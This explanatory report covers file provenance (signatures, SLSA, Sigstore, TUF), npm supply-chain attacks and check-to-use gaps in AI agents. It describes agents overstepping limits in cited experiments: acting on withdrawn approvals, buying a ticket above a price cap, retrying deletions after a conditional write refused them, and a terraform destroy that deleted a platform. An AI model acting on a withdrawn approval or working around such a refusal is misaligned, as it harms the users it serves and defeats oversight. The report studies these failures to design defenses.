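A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. A signed origin record can also show which system produced the file and what it was made from. Neither can prove that the file is current or suits the agent's task. Both are still stronger evidence than the lineage and serial values in a Terraform state file, because anyone who can edit the state file can change those values, but forging a signature requires the signer's key.

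### Signatures and attestations

A signer has two linked keys. The secret key produces the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The reader has to confirm from another source whose public key it is, since anyone can make a pair of keys and sign a file with them.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of the industry guidelines for software security, divides it into a claim, a subject (the artifacts the claim is about) and a signature over both. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* identifies each artifact by its hash, so an attestation still applies after someone renames or moves the file.

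If the bookshop's owner had attached a signed attestation to the March export, stating that it was a complete list of customers from the live database, an agent could have answered three of the four questions about the file: which database it described, who made it and for what purpose, and whether anyone had altered it. The signature would let the agent trace a false statement to the owner, but the agent would still have to trust that the statement was true. It would also have to query the database to answer the fourth question, whether the list was current.

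### From source code to installation

Software publishers use these records more than anyone else. Suppose the bookshop's website takes card payments with a fictional package called paylib. Paylib's maintainers write the source code, a build service turns it into a package, and the bookshop's agent downloads the package from a public registry. Someone could tamper with the software at any of these steps.

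in-toto is a framework for checking that every step took place as planned. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a machine, produces a signed link file recording the command and the files involved. A verifier can then compare the link files with the layout. If the package that reaches the registry differs from the one the build service produced, the files no longer match from one step to the next.

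SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) focuses on the build. Its provenance record lists the package's hash, the service that built it, the source repository and the settings. At Build Level 1, the record only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing the signing key.

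Sigstore is a free signing service that spares maintainers from guarding a secret key for years. The build job presents a token that identifies it, such as by the name of its repository and workflow. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new public key. The job signs the package with the matching secret key, then deletes that key. A public log stores the package's hash, the signature and the certificate. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can delete them.

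According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for only ten minutes, and the signing must happen within that time. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the log adds its own timestamp, so a user can later confirm that the certificate was valid at signing. The signature on a five-year-old release can still pass this check today, so passing doesn't show that the release is current.

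| Signed record | Signer | What a failed check can mean |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto layout | Project owner | Someone altered the plan, or it has expired |
| in-toto link file | Whoever performed the step | Someone skipped the step, an unauthorized person did it, or a file changed between steps |
| SLSA provenance | Build service | The package is a different file, or came from another source or builder |
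| Sigstore certificate and log entry | Sigstore | The signer is not the expected one, or signed outside the ten minutes |

The registry can verify these records when it receives a package, and the bookshop's agent or its installer can verify them when downloading it. SLSA warns that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The verifier checks that a builder it trusts signed the record and that the hash in the record matches the package. It then compares the recorded source repository and build settings with the values it expects.

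The publisher can declare the expected values for an origin check, or a package's name can be tied permanently to one repository, as in the Go language. Another option is to accept the first version as it is and raise an alarm if a later version has a different origin. A check can fail for a harmless reason, such as maintainers moving to a new build service. The agent can't tell a move from an attack by looking at the package, so it should stop and find out why the check failed.

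### Two attacks on npm packages

Two attacks in 2026 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, tested these records. In one attack the malicious package lacked the usual record, and in the other it had a genuine one.

On 31 March an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of axios, a popular library for making web requests. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares the registry's entries for the legitimate version 1.14.0 and the malicious version 1.14.1. The listed publisher changed from the project's automated release job to a personal account, whose email address had also changed. The project also had SLSA attestations, but VentureBeat (2026) concludes that none of these safeguards mattered.

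An installer that compared each version's origin record with the previous version's would still have stopped at 1.14.1. One that verifies a record only when it finds one would have let the release through, because there was no record to verify. The comparison might not have caught the attacker's other release, 0.30.4, because a missing record is a warning only if earlier versions had one, and the project still published its older 0.x versions with a long-lived password-like token.

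The malicious code was in a separate package that the attacker had added to axios as a dependency, so npm installed it automatically along with axios. A SLSA level covers a package but not its dependencies, so a verifier has to check each dependency separately.

The attack on TanStack, which makes libraries for building websites, was harder to detect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within about six minutes on 11 May. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) traces the attack through three steps:

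1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's automated jobs ran code from such proposals with the project's own permissions.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release job also used.
3. When the release job loaded the planted files, they read its identity token from memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

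Sigstore accepted the token because it was real. The resulting attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service. An installer that compared all three with the expected values would have found no difference.

Reports disagree about which level of provenance the packages had. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) repeats a statement by the security company StepSecurity that they had valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA replies that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids what the attacker did, because it requires that no build can plant files in another's cache or access the signing credentials. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its published requirements support it on this point. StepSecurity's broader point, that provenance identifies the pipeline that made a package but can't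 show that the pipeline did what its owners intended, holds at either level. Level 3 wouldn't help if an attacker got malicious code into the source.

The useful evidence was outside the attestations. Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm during them. Standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. Rebuilding the packages from the same source on a separate, clean system could also have revealed the attack if their builds were reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file. The rebuilt packages would then have differed from the poisoned ones.

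### Old releases with valid signatures

Suppose paylib 2.3 has a security flaw and the maintainers release 2.4 to fix it. The signature and provenance of 2.3 are still valid. An attacker who controls the bookshop's network connection, or a mirror (a server that holds copies of the registry's files), can exploit this without forging anything. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers the client an older release than one it was offered before. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same old information so that the client doesn't detect new releases.

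The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software updates that counters both attacks. It rests partly on a principle from The Update Framework's *Security*: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own file, version number and expiry date:

- **Root** lists the keys that clients should accept for every role, including root itself.
- **Targets** lists the size and hash of each package on offer. It can delegate some packages to other signers, who keep their own lists.
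- **Snapshot** lists the latest version number of every targets list, so an attacker can't combine lists from different dates.
- **Timestamp** gives the version of the latest snapshot file. An automated process signs it again at short intervals.

The client starts with a trusted root file that came with its software. It notes the time and then works through the files in this order:

1. **Root.** It fetches any newer root files one at a time. Each must have a version number exactly one higher than the last, with enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. The newest must not have expired.
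2. **Timestamp.** It checks the signature, rejects a lower version number than it has seen before and rejects an expired file. If the version is the same as last time, there is nothing new and it stops.
3. **Snapshot.** The file must match the version in the timestamp file, have a valid signature and be unexpired. No targets list may have gone back to a lower version or disappeared.
4. **Targets.** The list must match the version in the snapshot file, have a valid signature and be unexpired.
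5. **Package.** The client downloads the package and compares its hash with the one in the targets list.

If any check fails, the client discards the file, stops the update and reports the problem. The application can't access the package until the package passes every check.

Suppose each paylib timestamp file expires after seven days, and its version number is the day in June on which the process signed it. The maintainers release 2.4 on 10 June. An attacker has kept a copy of timestamp file 9, which leads to paylib 2.3 and expires on 16 June.

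| Date | Latest file the client has seen | File the attacker sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 11 | 9 | Refused, because 9 is lower than 11 |
| 12 June | 8 | 9 | Accepted, so the client doesn't learn about paylib 2.4 |
| 12 June | 8 | 9, with a later expiry date typed in | Refused, because the signature no longer matches |
| 17 June | 8 | 9 | Refused, because the file expired on 16 June |

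The attack in the second row works, but the expiry date limits it to a few days. Before that date, a client that last checked on 8 June can't detect that file 9 is out of date, because the version number alone doesn't show whether a newer file exists. After it, the client still can't get paylib 2.4 from this attacker, but it can detect that something is wrong.

A version number and an expiry date protect against different problems, so a system with only one of them is still vulnerable. An in-toto layout has an expiry date but no version number, so an attacker could replay an older layout until it expires, according to in-toto's security advisory *GHSA-73jv-h86v-c2vh*. The security firm X41 recommended adding a counter. The in-toto project treats the problem as outside its scope and recommends using a system like TUF to deliver the layouts.

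Shorter expiry times limit how long a freeze can last, but they make every client depend on the regular signing process. If that process breaks down for a week in the paylib example, clients will refuse to update even though nobody is attacking them. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as the most controversial part of the design because they address such a narrow threat.

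TUF also limits the damage from stolen keys. The timestamp key has to be on a connected computer, where a thief is most likely to reach it. With that key alone, a thief could keep hiding paylib 2.4 until the snapshot file expired, but couldn't offer a malicious package, because the key for the targets list should be offline. A thief with more keys could sign a file with a very high version number, and clients would then reject every later legitimate file as a rollback. To recover, the maintainers replace the stolen keys in the root file. Clients then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files so that they can accept lower version numbers again.

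TUF can show that a file is the newest one its publisher has released, but its contents may still be out of date. If the bookshop's owner published a signed customer list every quarter, the March list would pass all five steps in May even with 200 customers missing. The difference hardly matters for a software package, because the user wants the newest release, but a customer list describes something that changes between releases. An expiry date would limit how long an agent could trust the list, but the list could become wrong the day after the owner signed it.

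### Records for data and documents

W3C's PROV model can describe the origin of any kind of file using three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a database. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is the person, organization or program responsible for an activity.

In PROV's terms, the bookshop's newsletter list is an entity. An export activity produced it this morning from another entity, the live customer database, and a colleague was the responsible agent. If the record also showed that the export left out customers who had declined the newsletter, an AI agent could see that the list shouldn't be used to decide which accounts to delete. PROV provides a vocabulary for such a record, but someone has to write it, and the vocabulary doesn't prevent false entries. A company that wanted protection against forgery would also have to sign its PROV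 records.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for signed records that accompany photographs, videos, sound recordings and some documents. These records, called Content Credentials, can show which camera or program made a file and how it was later edited, and they contain a hash that ties them to the content. An agent that found an unexplained photograph of a damaged delivery could use them to learn when the photograph was taken and on what device, but not whether it shows the right parcel. Many websites and programs strip Content Credentials when they process a file, and an agent is unlikely to find them on a database export or a Terraform state file.

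Records that people copy by hand from one site to another are much less reliable. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the origins and licenses of more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models, and published its audit in 2023. On popular hosting sites, license information was missing for more than 70% of the datasets, and error rates exceeded 50%. An agent that trusted the label on a hosting page could easily have got the dataset's terms of use wrong. The audit's corrected records would help only with the datasets it covered.

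The group's second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), shows how a correct record of permissions can become outdated. It examined about 14,000 websites that supply text for training. Within a year, new restrictions covered at least 5% of all the text in C4, a large public collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Existing copies of C4 had not changed, so any signature on them would still have been valid.

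### Files with no record, and files made by agents

Most of the files that misled agents in the incidents described earlier would have had no signed record. Companies rarely sign internal wiki pages, project notes or archives on an old laptop. An agent that finds an unlabelled customers.csv can compute its hash and look for a matching attestation, but it will usually find none. Unlike in the axios 1.14.1 case, the agent can't infer anything from the missing record, because nobody would have expected one.

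Signing everything wouldn't have prevented those incidents either. Grigorev's archived state file was his own and nobody had tampered with it, so a signature would have been valid when `terraform destroy` used the file to delete the course platform. A signature by the author of Amazon's outdated wiki page would have been valid too. Signatures might even have made matters worse if the agent or the engineer had taken them as evidence that the contents were right. A signed statement of purpose, such as "production state for the course platform", could have helped Grigorev's agent if it had compared the statement with its task of removing duplicates.

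Standards for agents themselves are less developed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no standard that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the running model is the one described. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents discover and contact each other, uses signatures to detect tampering but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other systems. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, excludes identity by design.

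These gaps also affect the files that agents write. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the credentials that programs use to log in to a service. If ten agents at the bookshop share one key, a record based on that key can show that one of them wrote a note, but not which one.

Even if each agent had its own key, a signature on the note about 4,800 customers would show which agent wrote it and when, but not that the count came from March. To learn that, the next agent would need a record naming the March export as the note's source, which PROV allows. It would then have to check whether that export was still current.

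## Why can a check pass and the action still be wrong?

A check can give the right answer and still be out of date when the agent acts on it. Suppose the bookshop's agent looks up an account at 10:00, sees that the customer has closed it, and deletes it at 10:30. If the customer reopened the account at 10:20, the agent has deleted an open account. The check-to-use gap is the time between checking something and acting on it. Security researchers call a flaw caused by a change during this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerability.

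The problem is much older than AI agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case. A program with special privileges checks that a user may open a file, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one. Operating systems counter this by combining the check and the use into one atomic operation, so nothing else can happen between them.

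### Why agents leave a long gap

A database usually finishes a transaction in milliseconds. An agent takes seconds to minutes because the model has to generate text between tool calls, and some agents run for hours or days (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CoAgent*). Agents also read widely, for instance by searching a whole code repository, so more of what they read can change before they act.

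A check can become outdated within a few seconds. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that runs packaged programs. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong software image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a small share of live traffic. Agent A listed the faulty services at the start. Agent B read the service's image after 4.5 seconds and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. Agent A repaired its three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside its task. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the right image.

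Waiting for a person's approval further lengthens the gap between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, and found that both run an approved action without rereading the approval or the state of the system the action affects. The paper also collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, that let one of three agent products do something the user's approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, which had been too narrow for what ran. In the other five, something had changed. For example, the agent OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even if someone had rewritten it since. Grigorev similarly approved `terraform destroy` with an earlier state file in mind.

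### The AWS outage of October 2025

One of the best-documented failures of this kind involved conventional automation rather than an AI agent. Late on 19 October 2025, AWS's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the programs that maintain DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate a service's name into its servers' addresses.

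One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan that assigns servers to each endpoint, a name that customers' software connects to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently in separate locations, so that the others can continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Then it works through the endpoints. On 19 October the following happened:

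1. One Enactor began to apply a plan but had to keep retrying several endpoints, and fell far behind.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check that the plan was newer was by now out of date.
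6. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age. The endpoint was using that plan, so its DNS record lost every address.

Attempts to connect to DynamoDB in the region began to fail at 11:48 p.m. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but the failures this caused in other AWS services lasted until that afternoon. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

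The Enactors updated each endpoint atomically, in a single transaction, so two Enactors working at once couldn't leave it with a mixture of two plans. This didn't help, because they compared the plans' ages only once, at the start, outside the transaction. Comparing them again inside each update would have stopped the old plan. The clean-up also relied on a plan's age without checking whether an endpoint was using it. An agent that checks 200 accounts and then deletes them one by one has the same weakness as the first Enactor, and the last account on its list is the most likely to have changed since the check.

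### How often do agents leave the gap open?

There is little research on this question. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions, only two of which were mainly about the gap between checking something and using it.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, an early test built from existing office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Lilienthal and Hong kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls. By hand, they labeled a task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. They labeled 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable. The label means that a badly timed change could cause an error, so the figure is weak evidence of how often errors would occur.

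Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses with GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date:

- **Rewriting the prompt** to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the tool calls** for risky pairs, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
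- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the model doesn't have to think between the check and the action. In the messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the cases that the monitor detected, since 14% of 56 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. If so, the fall to 8% could partly reflect missed detections. The shorter gap is the more reliable result. But a fused tool also prevents the model from reacting to what the check found, so the tool needs its own rule for when not to act.

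Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites. These agents look at a page, typically spend 5 to 15 seconds reasoning, and then click. All ten failed on at least one type of page change during that delay. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost at most $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was reasoning, and all ten agents still bought the ticket. Three of the agents select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so they avoided clicking on pop-ups that had moved into the button's place. This didn't prevent them from buying the $700 ticket, because the price had changed but the button had not.

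Warning one of these agents in its prompt about page changes had no measurable effect. Jiang and colleagues then added a program that recorded changes to the page while the model was reasoning and canceled the click if it found any. This blocked the failure in all 14 cases, each run ten times, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. The page could still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also trigger the program, so it may stop the agent unnecessarily on a busy page.

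Santos-Grueiro's experiments show that newer models still have the problem. The agents had to change records on local services, and their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After an agent began, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows in how many runs the agent made the change anyway.

| Model | No signal | Told about the change | Could look up the status |
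|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's filters refused some tasks. In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to find out about the change. But in 14 of the 36, rereading the record would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those and Sonnet 5.5 in nine. The last column mostly reflects whether the agent checked again. GPT-5.6 Sol queried the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. These models nearly always respected a change once they knew about it, so the weak point was whether they checked again.

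### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

A lock prevents anyone else from altering a record between the agent's check and its own change. The agent acquires the lock before checking the record and releases it after changing it. Databases routinely use locks, but they hold them for milliseconds. An agent that held one while it reasoned or waited for approval would block everyone else for minutes or hours. Two agents can also deadlock, each waiting for a record that the other has locked. On tasks where several agents needed the same records, Lyu and colleagues counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial with standard locking, and running the agents in parallel was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after another.

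An agent that crashes while holding a lock may never release it, so engineers often use a lease, which is a lock that expires. But an agent can pause for longer than its lease lasts, then carry on as if it still held the lease. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains that checking the expiry time just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program could pause between the check and the write, or the network could delay the write request.

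Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants a lease. Suppose one program gets a lease with token 33 and then stalls until the lease expires. A second program gets token 34 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage service rejects it because it has already accepted a write with token 34. To do this, the storage service has to store the highest token it has received and compare it with every request. AWS's plans were already ordered, so each plan's position could have served as its token. An endpoint that had received a newer plan would then have rejected the delayed Enactor's old one.

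### Making a write depend on the version

In a conditional write, the agent sends its change together with the version of the record it read, and the server makes the change only if the record still has that version. The server compares the versions and makes the change in one atomic step, so the agent doesn't need to lock the record, however long it takes to decide.

On the web, the server attaches a version label called an ETag to each record it sends out. The agent returns that label in a header called If-Match when it asks for a change. Here is how this would work for the bookshop's closed account, assuming that the shop's server uses simple version numbers as labels:

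| Time | Event | Current version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the account | 17 | The server reports it as closed, with ETag "17" |
| 10:05 | The agent asks the owner to approve the deletion | 17 | The agent waits |
| 10:20 | The customer reopens the account | 18 | The server saves the change |
| 10:30 | The owner approves, and the agent sends the deletion with If-Match "17" | 18 | The server refuses with error 412, "Precondition Failed" |
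| 10:31 | The agent reads the account again | 18 | It finds the account open and drops the deletion |

Without the If-Match header, the server would have deleted the account at 10:30. The HTTP standard's rules on conditional requests, edited by Fielding, recommend using these requests to prevent "lost updates", where one program accidentally overwrites another's change. Terraform applies the same principle when it refuses a stale saved plan. *Concurrency control*, a technical standard from GIG Cymru, the Welsh health service, requires servers to reject any request that omits the header with error 428, which would protect records from an agent that forgot to include it.

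*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies the idea to agents that edit the same code. Every file has a version counter, and an agent must state the version it expects when it writes. If that version is out of date, the write fails and the agent receives the file's current contents and a list of what changed, so it can adjust its plan without rereading everything. The agent also gets a short reservation on the file, which prevents two agents from endlessly invalidating each other's edits.

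The harness, rather than the model, should keep track of the version number. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested conditional writes on a PostgreSQL database with proposals from small open models. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the database accepted a write it should have refused. This happened in 14.7% of the decisions based on Phi-4-mini's proposals, and in none when the harness supplied the version it had recorded.

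An agent can also get around the protection after a refusal by fetching the new version number and resending the same deletion. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models in cases where no retry was safe. When the models were told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried 48.2% of the time. When they were given the current record and told that a required condition no longer held, they retried 5.2% of the time. Naming the condition reduced this to 1.6%.

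### When the version is the wrong thing to check

A version number changes with every edit, including harmless ones. If the customer in the example had only corrected a phone number at 10:20, the server would have refused to delete the account even though it was still closed. In Zheng and colleagues' main test, the version check blocked 80% of the actions that remained safe after a change. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the rate will differ elsewhere. Their alternative makes the write depend on the facts that justify it, for instance "delete account 311 if it is still closed". This blocked no safe actions and allowed no unsafe ones, as long as the condition covered everything that mattered.

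Conditions often leave something out. When Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, the database carried out the unsafe action every time. The version check caught three of the five. The other two involved changes in a different table, so the record's own version didn't change. If the bookshop stored orders separately from accounts, a new order wouldn't change the account's version, and an agent could delete an account with an order on its way.

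Adding "and nothing refers to this record" to the condition prevented the unsafe deletion only if another program had already saved its reference. When the reference and the deletion overlapped, the database still made the unsafe deletion in all 100 trials. Having both programs lock the record before they started prevented this. Every program that can create a reference therefore has to lock the record first.

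An approval can also end without any change to the record. Santos-Grueiro had coding agents fix bugs and publish the result, and silently withdrew their permission to publish to production. A release service that checked only whether the code repository had changed accepted all 12 publications by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5, while one that checked the permission in the same step as the publication accepted none.

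Checking an approval and making the change in one step is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the data. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a permit for one exact change, which expires and works only once. The data service uses up the permit in the same step as it makes the change. The owner can't cancel a permit once it's issued, so a withdrawn approval may remain usable until the permit expires.

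### When a service offers no conditional write

Some services don't support If-Match and may ignore it without returning an error. Fielding confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list that a server may ignore an optional header it doesn't support. An agent could then send a deletion that it believed was conditional, and the server would carry it out regardless. Strauss (2025) adds that a server may apply If-Match to some records and ignore it for others that have no ETag, so a missing ETag is a warning sign. The agent can also test the server by sending a harmless update to a disposable record, with a deliberately wrong ETag in the If-Match header. If the server accepts the update, it isn't checking If-Match.

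Without a conditional write, the agent can still make the gap between check and change much shorter by having ordinary code reread the record immediately before changing it. In Zheng and colleagues' busiest test, where 16 other programs were changing records and most of those changes were harmful, 66.0% of writes without any check were unsafe. Rereading just before the write cut this to zero, and the unsafe rate with rereading never exceeded 0.2% in any timed test. But when the researchers deliberately placed a change between the reread and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without the reread. Rereading therefore protects well against changes that coincide with the write by chance, but an attacker who can control the timing can get around it. For a long list of deletions, the code should reread each record just before deleting it, although the extra checks take time.

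The owner can also prevent other changes to the records during the clean-up by pausing scheduled jobs or closing the shop's website. This works only if the agent rereads the records after the pause begins.

Another option is to make the action reversible. Lyu and colleagues' system requires each tool to register a way of undoing a change before making it, such as restoring the previous configuration. Other agents can then keep working, and the system notifies an agent if something it read has changed. Parallel agents finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, and their correctness was within 5% of that of agents working in turn. The bookshop's agent could disable an account first and delete it a month later, giving a customer who had reopened it time to complain.

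Jiang and colleagues suggest having a model compare the result of each action with what the agent intended. They warn that the model's judgments can vary from run to run and that each one needs an extra model call. Because this check comes after the action, there is no gap between the check and the action in which the data could change, but the check can help with a deletion only if a copy of the data still exists.

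## When is a check worth its cost?

Checking a file takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the file is to be wrong, how reliable the check is and how much damage a wrong file would do. Search engines faced part of this problem long before AI agents existed, because they answer questions from stored copies of web pages, which can go out of date.

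### How quickly a copy goes out of date

A search engine's crawler is a program that revisits web pages and refreshes the stored copies. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000), Cho and Garcia-Molina modeled a page's changes as a Poisson process, meaning they happen at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. If a page changes at rate r, the chance that a copy of age t is still current is e^(−rt). For a page that changes once every 30 days on average, the chance is 97% after a day, 79% after a week and 37% after 30 days. The Poisson model is still the standard assumption in research on crawlers, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025).

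A crawler that refreshes a copy as often as the page changes keeps it current only 63% of the time, because some changes come soon after a refresh. Keeping it current 80% of the time takes slightly more than two refreshes per change.

### Dividing a limited number of checks

A crawler can't refresh every page as often as it should. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that it keeps more copies current by visiting all pages equally often than by visiting them in proportion to their rates of change.

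Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the crawler can make one visit a day. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a 50% chance that the day's change has already happened. If it has, the new copy stays current for the remaining 12 hours, so the expected gain is six hours. The same reasoning gives 40 minutes for the fast page, because its next change comes sooner.

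The best division of visits can give none to the pages that change fastest. This table shows the best division of five visits a day among five pages.

| Changes per day | Best number of visits per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0 |

To estimate the effect on the real web, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages daily for four months in 1999. They predicted that, with an average of one visit per page per month, 12% of copies would be current if visits were proportional to how often each page changed, 57% if all pages were visited equally often, and 62% if visits were divided in the best way.

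An agent shouldn't ignore whatever changes fastest, as the crawler does. A crawler has to refresh its copies before anyone asks for them, whereas an agent about to delete an account can identify which record matters. It can look up fast-changing facts when it needs them instead of storing them. The crawler's calculation also treats every page as equally important, but an agent may use one note to write a greeting and another to delete a database.

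Agents are not good at choosing which notes to check. Nakayashiki gave agents six stored memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two before acting. One memory prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. In the main run, agents looked up that memory's source in about one episode in five, and only 34 of 150 decisions matched the current record. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices with the prohibition's source, 145 of 150 decisions matched.

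Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made little difference to what agents checked. A one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on an action they were considering worked much better, raising the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points in a similar test. It directed agents to a memory that, if wrong, could change their plan.

### A rule for a single check

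The following rule is this report's own illustration, not a published result. It uses five quantities besides the file's age, t:

- **r** is the average rate at which the thing the file describes changes.
- **q** is the chance that the file describes the wrong target.
- **L** is the loss from acting on a wrong file.
- **d** is the chance that the check catches the error.
- **c** is the cost of the check.

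The file is right only if it describes the correct target and nothing has changed, which has a probability of (1 − q)e^(−rt). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that something is wrong. Multiplying by d and L gives the loss that the check can be expected to prevent. The agent should therefore check when

d × [1 − (1 − q)e^(−rt)] × L > c

Suppose the target changes once every 30 days on average, and a one-minute check catches 90% of errors. Losses in the table are in minutes of work.

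| Chance of wrong target (q) | Loss (L) | When a check pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | Once the file is about 3.5 days old |
| 0 | 1,000 minutes | Once the file is about 48 minutes old |
| 0.01 | 10 minutes | Once the file is about 3.2 days old |
| 0.01 | 1,000 minutes | Immediately, even for a brand-new file |

In the last row, a 1% chance of the wrong target makes the check worth nine minutes, even for a file that has not aged. When a wrong action would lose a lot of time, the file's age matters much less than whether the target is right. If the loss were only one minute, a check would never be worthwhile, because it would take more time than it could save.

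After a successful check, t resets to zero. An agent that checks and then waits an hour for approval should therefore check again before acting if it risks losing 1,000 minutes of work.

The rule uses the same d for both kinds of error, which is often too generous. For example, when a Terraform state file belongs to another system, d is zero for a refresh, so the agent needs one of the checks on the target's identity instead.

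### When the agent can decline to act

The rule also assumes that an agent loses nothing by stopping after a failed check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for what is lost by not acting. In its example, an agent has a customer's address that was stored 60 days ago. The agent can use it unchecked to send routine documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

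They show that a check is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, and failing to ship costs 100 minutes of work. A one-minute check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the address is good or bad. Their formulas then give these choices:

| Loss from using a wrong address | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 211 minutes | Ship without checking |
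| About 211 to 8,100 minutes | Check, and ship only if the address passes |
| Above 8,100 minutes | Don't ship, and don't check |

Under the simpler rule, a check would be worthwhile once the loss reached about 11 minutes. The thresholds differ because this check stops 18% of shipments, half of them mistakenly, and each stop loses 100 minutes. In the last row, an address that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too high for such a large loss, so checking would waste time unless a more reliable check were available.

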